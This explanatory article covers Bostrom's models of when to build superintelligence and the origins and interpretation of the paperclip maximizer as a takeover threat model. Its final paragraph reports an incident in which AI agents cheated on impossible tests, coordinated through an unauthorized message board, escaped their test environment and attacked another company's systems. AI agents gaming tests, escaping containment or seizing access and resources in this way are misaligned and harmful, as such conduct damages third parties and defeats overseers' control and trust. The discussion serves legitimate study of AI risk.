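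If nanotechnology has a risk of n and AI has a risk of a, delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk below (a − n) / (1 − n). With an initial AI risk of 20% and a nanotechnology risk of 1%, reducing the AI risk to 19% is enough. If the nanotechnology risk is also 20%, no amount of safety research can make the delay worthwhile. The argument therefore holds only for some values of these risks. Taking "great care" is also in tension with building superintelligence "as soon as possible", because care usually takes time.

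The timing argument also relies on the first-mover argument. Bostrom says superintelligence would speed up every other technology, including nanotechnology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, compares this to fitting a century of progress into a decade, and the last century's inventions include the atomic bomb. A single friendly AI without rivals could keep new weapons under control, but several evenly matched AIs serving different governments might not. If half the nanotechnology risk remained after superintelligence arrived, the total risk of developing superintelligence first would rise to 24%, and delay would be safer if it brought the AI risk below about 16%.

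The premise that superintelligence will come anyway supports building it soon less than it seems to, because people can influence the order in which technologies arrive even if they eventually build everything they can. Bostrom calls the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones *differential technological development*. The timing argument applies this strategy to superintelligence and nanotechnology. But the strategy applies equally to superintelligence and the research that would make it safe, and in that case it recommends doing the safety research first.

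### From ten million years to "probably bad"

In the same year, Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated that if people could settle the nearby galaxies, every second of delay would lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives, even if all of them were ordinary biological humans. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of even one billion years is ten million.

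The two papers are compatible. The timing argument supports speed only as a way to lower the total risk, and *Astronomical Waste* recommends waiting if that would lower it more. Under a later model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in a 2026 footnote, people should wait until the yearly proportional gain in safety is no bigger than the yearly risk from other dangers. For example, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, waiting another year is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.08 percentage points to that 80%.

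In the 2014 book, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but he no longer wanted it as soon as possible. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes, summarizes his view that faster computer hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, "which is probably bad". He thought the risk of waiting was low compared with the risk of the transition itself. The notes add that this conclusion holds if all possible future people count. If only people now alive count, speed looks better, because advanced technology might save them from dying.

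According to the notes, Kenzi Amodei thinks Bostrom underrates the risk of waiting. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations, so something may usually destroy civilizations before they spread through space. It is probably not an AI like the paperclip maximizer, which would spread through space itself and be just as visible. This would make other dangers more worrying and strengthen the case for speed. But the obstacle could equally be one that humans have already passed, such as the origin of life, and an AI could also destroy its makers without spreading through space.

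### Optimal timing for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when building superintelligence would be best for people now alive, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

The average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

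(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%.

In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says the calculation shows only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy on these assumptions. He does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of launching later. The threshold is so high because the calculation assumes very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

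His next model allows waiting. People continue to die at the present rate until the launch, while safety research cuts the AI risk by a fixed percentage each year. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which safety improves. The initial risk doesn't appear in this expression. It affects how long people wait, but not the risk they finally accept. These figures come from applying the formula to an initial risk of 50%:

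| Yearly cut in AI risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly, and people die waiting for very little if it hardly improves at all.

Bostrom also thinks safety research will speed up once researchers have the system itself to study. So he divides the time before launch into two phases, the first lasting until the AI exists and the second covering any pause before its makers deploy it widely. He expects very fast safety progress in the first weeks or months of the pause, then fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some it is even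 worth hurrying through the first phase to reach this faster progress sooner, and he sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He adds tests in a further version, so that developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This rule is better than any fixed date, but it helps only if the developers are willing and able to wait.

Close competition makes an unrivalled AI less likely, but it also shortens the kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive, in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. He favours this kind because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the lead is only a few months, a year-long pause would require an agreement or a government. Bostrom worries that government pauses could push the work into military programmes or become permanent.

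### Objections to the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the restriction to people now alive very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people take the far future seriously. Häggström suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom leave readers thinking that rushing is sensible, while still being able to answer objections by saying he was only calculating what one moral view implies.

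Bostrom gave much the same answer to similar complaints online. He said he didn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He added that philosophers often work out what a single position implies, and that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. One critic agreed that governments favour the living but replied that favouring them is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

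The critic is right, and the difference changes the results considerably. In the table's case where safety improves by 5% a year, the best wait is about 9 years and the risk at launch is 32%. If the only change to Bostrom's model is that people value humanity's survival, whoever is alive to enjoy it, as much as a 1,400-year life of their own, the best wait grows to about 25 years and the risk falls to 14%. So even people who care mainly about themselves might want to wait much longer than the paper suggests.

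Another critic pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second horrifying, and the first is arguably worse because it probably leaves no future generations. Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The distinction is reasonable, but his model doesn't include it, and it doesn't address the point about future generations.

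Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on building superintelligence, reject the idea that the only alternative to gambling on it now is to let dying people die. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that medical research can continue without superintelligence. Bostrom's models partly support them. He finds that the best launch date could be considerably later if treatments for ageing arrived first. But he expects substantial reductions in mortality to come slowly, because treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

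Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers take such a risk, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. Life expectancy calculations can't settle this, because someone could accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still object to a company taking the risk on their behalf.

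## Where the paperclip example came from and how it spread

Bostrom was not the first to imagine an AI that ruins the world while doing an ordinary job. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more supercomputers for the task. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat the suggestion in their standard AI textbook, without a date. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over Earth's resources, but this hardly tests Minsky's idea, which concerns a machine with no other goal and the power to take whatever it wants.

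Bostrom used a similar example in *Existential Risks*, a year before the paperclip example. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the mistake as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. People want the answer because it serves other things they care about, but the machine pursues it no matter what it destroys.

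Paperclips make a simpler story, because a machine working on a mathematical problem needs matter only as a means and might stop once it had its answer. Unlike a proof, trillions of tonnes of paperclips are not worth having, so the paperclip example better illustrates how arbitrary a goal could be. The mathematical problem better illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could require enormous resources.

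### Who first wrote about paperclips

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. He described hostile AIs with no human qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He neither explained the phrase nor presented it as a new idea.

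Bostrom presented his paper that summer at a conference in Baden-Baden. The conference ran from 28 July to 2 August, according to the *Pre-Conference Proceedings of the Special Focus Symposium on CATALLACTICS* (2003), which another group of participants produced for it. Yudkowsky's message came about four and a half months earlier, but authors usually submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom could have written his two passages before March.

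Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclip example. Bostrom may have thought of it himself, or it may already have been circulating among people who read each other's work, so that a citation seemed unnecessary.

Yudkowsky has tentatively claimed the idea. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript from MIRI, the research institute where he works, Harris asks whether the thought experiment originated with Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answers, then adds, "It could still be Bostrom." He explains that somebody had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". In 2023 he offered $200 for an even earlier message that he remembered writing, but nobody seems to have found it.

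Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention, and Bostrom gave the earliest known account of what such an AI would do to Earth. It is unclear who thought of the example first, or whether one got it from the other in conversation. Later writers have credited both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explaining the paperclip maximizer on his blog in 2012, connected it with Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traced the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

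### What kind of mistake it illustrates

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also differ over how the AI comes to want paperclips. In an outer alignment failure, people give an AI the wrong goal, and it pursues that goal. In an inner alignment failure, people aim at one goal, but training produces an AI that pursues another. The usual comparison for inner alignment failure is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. But people ended up wanting sex, sweet food and much else, and many use contraception.

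These terms came into use around 2019, so applying them to a 2003 text takes some interpretation. The well-meaning team in Bostrom's example makes a mistake "in designing its goal system". That sounds like an outer failure, in which programmers specify the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky says he meant an inner failure, in which researchers try to build a useful AI but fail to control what goal it ends up with. He told Harris that he was worried about an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is a rule that scores every outcome). The highest-scoring outcome would happen to involve a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. In this version nobody asks for paperclips, and the AI ends up pursuing something worthless.

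The shapes are tiny because smaller ones take less material. A one-gram steel paperclip contains roughly 10²² atoms. If the AI's goal counts objects of a certain shape regardless of size, and a thousand atoms are enough to make one, the AI could make about 10¹⁹ of them from that paperclip. Yudkowsky has since said that the size isn't essential, and that the AI might just as well build giant mechanical clocks. His point is that the product would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies.

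Yudkowsky thinks retelling distorted the example into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. According to the MIRI transcript, he objects that the first artificial general intelligence will come from a research laboratory, whose staff won't be stupid enough to tell it to make paperclips. In October 2022 he complained on Twitter that the lesson people usually draw is "false and not valuable". This confused a user of the discussion site LessWrong, who posted *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?* because nearly every introduction to AI risk seemed to use the example that way. One reply defended a version of the usual lesson, that people must be extremely precise with an AI that does exactly what they say. Another asked why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to object.

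Yudkowsky's early messages do not clearly support his account. The one from March 2003 mentions manufacturing and an infinite number of paperclips, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention molecules or training that goes wrong. In February 2004 he discussed the example on SL4, a mailing list he had founded. Another member, Keith Henson, suggested that the AI might start thinking about what paperclips are for and switch to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". This advice applies to people who choose the wrong goal at least as well as it does to people whose training goes wrong.

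Yudkowsky may well have described the molecular version somewhere else, as he remembers, but nobody has found that message, so the claim that it came first rests on his memory.

Stating the goal more carefully could prevent an outer failure, but it would not be enough to prevent an inner one, because an AI can come out of training with a different goal from the one its developers stated. Since developers now train language models instead of writing goals into them, Yudkowsky's version is closer to how people build AI today. But developers still have to choose what to reward, so they can also make the mistake Bostrom described.

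### The squiggle maximizer

LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, has adopted his reading. Its reference entry used to be called "Paperclip Maximizer" and stated that Bostrom had first described the idea in 2003. According to the revision history on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister forum, Raymond Arnold renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer" and traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003". A later edit removed the conversations and gave Yudkowsky's mailing-list message as the first mention.

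LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, last edited in April 2023, now defines the AI as one that values something like "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". According to a historical note on the page, many people took the example to be about an AI told to make paperclips, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant an inner alignment failure.

Some readers of the site agreed that a squiggle maximizer is a useful idea, but objected that it is a different idea and that a phrase's first meaning doesn't decide its current one. The change also put the new label on years of old posts about paperclip maximizers. These readers have a good case, because the entry now presents what Bostrom published as a common misreading of something nobody can find. It also still quotes his sentence about turning Earth and then space into paperclip factories.

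### From mailing lists to a computer game

The maximizer soon became a stock character on LessWrong. In 2008 Yudkowsky made it the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Most people feel some sympathy for a human opponent, which makes the puzzle harder to think about clearly, but they feel none for a paperclip maximizer. This use of the example didn't depend on whether anyone would ever build such an AI. Members named the character Clippy, after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, and in 2017 one of them posted about a "Paperclipperer" Halloween costume.

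The idea was also spreading beyond LessWrong. In October 2010, someone submitted the site's article to Reddit's programming forum, where it drew about 450 comments, according to Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer*. In his 2012 explanation, Aaronson warned readers against calling the machine a psychopath because, he wrote, the word suggests a departure from human norms, which never applied to the machine.

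The version most people know is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of maximizing paperclip production and converts Earth, then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. The factory is in Bostrom's own book, although Yudkowsky blames it on careless retelling. Bostrom had replaced the unexplained design error in his 2003 paper with a specific instruction. This makes the example easier to follow but also easier to dismiss, because a reader can decide never to give that instruction.

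The press, including The New Yorker in 2015, took up the example after the book came out. In a TED talk released that April, Bostrom used variations on it, such as an AI whose goal is to make people smile. In The Economist's version, from June 2016, the AI decides to amass paperclips, so nobody has made a mistake.

The game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017. The player is an AI that starts by making and selling paperclips, then uses the money to buy upgrades that gradually automate the work until the game almost plays itself. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* describes an AI that, "once tasked with making paperclips", turns the entire universe into them. Yudkowsky called the game lovely, although it uses the factory story he dislikes.

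The game doesn't explain how a real AI would get such a goal, but it gives players an experience the written versions lack. They hate nobody and know roughly what they are doing to the universe, but they carry on because they want the number to go up. Bostrom's point that indifference is enough for a catastrophe is easier to grasp from an evening of play than from his two sentences.

More recently, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has asked what life would be like among the machines. Making paperclips on that scale would take science and engineering, and the machines might wonder whether they could make iron by fusing lighter elements. Creative thought might need play and art to sustain it. If the machines ran different software, some might learn to cooperate and might develop something that works like friendship or love.

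If Arun is right, the society that made the paperclips could have value even if the paperclips had none, which challenges the assumption that a universe of paperclip factories would be worthless. But the machines would keep their art and friendships only as long as these helped production, and a superintelligence might well find a design that worked better without them. It is also unclear whether the machines would feel anything.

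### Companies as paperclip maximizers

Other writers have applied the example to human organizations. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang has suggested that Silicon Valley technologists find such stories plausible because they already know organizations that pursue one aim and ignore the harm to everyone else, namely companies. Nicholas Carr's essay *Is AI the Paperclip?* presents the AI industry as the maximizer and AI as the thing it keeps making more of, regardless of the consequences.

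The comparison with companies illustrates the maximizer's indifference better than its power. A company that seeks unlimited profit is still limited by courts, competitors, and employees who can leave, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence might have no equals. To the extent that companies resemble it, they do so most when they escape those limits, but people can make that argument about regulation and monopoly without mentioning AI.

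### Complaints about the example

Yudkowsky has noticed that the example puzzles different people for opposite reasons. People who greatly respect intelligence can easily believe that a superintelligence would be powerful, but wonder why something so clever would just make paperclips. Those who think of computers as lifeless machines find it obvious that one might make paperclips forever, but can't believe it would become powerful.

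The programmer Maciej Cegłowski belongs mostly to the first group. In a 2016 talk with the same main title as Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, he grants that the space of possible minds is large but doubts that a complex mind would have such a simple motive. He suggests that a paperclip maximizer would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe.

Yudkowsky answers this kind of doubt with another thought experiment. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food, doing research and defending themselves, since all of these would help them make more. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans.

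This shows that pursuing paperclips doesn't require stupidity. It doesn't answer Cegłowski's doubt that a mind complex enough to make those plans would want only one thing, because the people in the story have many other desires and want the paperclips only for the payment.

Yudkowsky separately replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Writers use an AI with one goal because the calculation is simpler. An AI might instead score two points for each paperclip and three for each staple. If a gram of steel makes one paperclip or three staples, the AI gets nine points per gram from staples and two from paperclips, so it fills the planet with staples. With a hundred such goals it might make a mixture of products, but people would still get nothing unless one of the goals concerned them.

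If one of the goals does concern people, the outcome depends on how the AI weighs its goals against each other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that the AIs in these discussions tend to look rather utilitarian, filling the universe with one favourite kind of thing. This happens when every extra unit counts as much as the last. Suppose instead that each extra unit counts for less, so that the AI maximizes

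log(matter used for paperclips) + 0.01 × log(matter left for people).

The AI would leave people 0.01/1.01 of the matter, or about 1%. With the same weights but no logarithms, it would leave them none. So an AI that cared about people only slightly might spare a good deal of the planet, as long as it valued each additional paperclip less than the one before. Cegłowski's suspicion that real motives are more complicated therefore matters more than Yudkowsky allows, though it offers no guarantee.

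In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?*, an October 2026 essay in Engelsberg Ideas, Erik J. Larson places the paperclip maximizer in a long line of thought experiments. One of them is Leibniz's thinking machine, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it and find only moving parts. Larson complains that such stories about AI reveal less about AI than about people's own intuitions and fears.

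Bostrom uses the paperclip example to illustrate the danger of building a superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe. He has said that he does not expect this particular disaster, so the example shouldn't be treated as a forecast. In the first of the two 2003 passages, he claims only that a superintelligence could have a goal like making paperclips, and that claim doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is.

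Defenders can now also point to real systems. In August 2026 the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI had unintentionally given AI agents impossible test tasks. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorized message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked to get better internet access partly because it might be generally useful. The incident is good evidence that AIs can seek resources and freedom of action without anyone telling them to, but much weaker evidence for a single fixed goal like making paperclips, since the agents were trying to pass a test.
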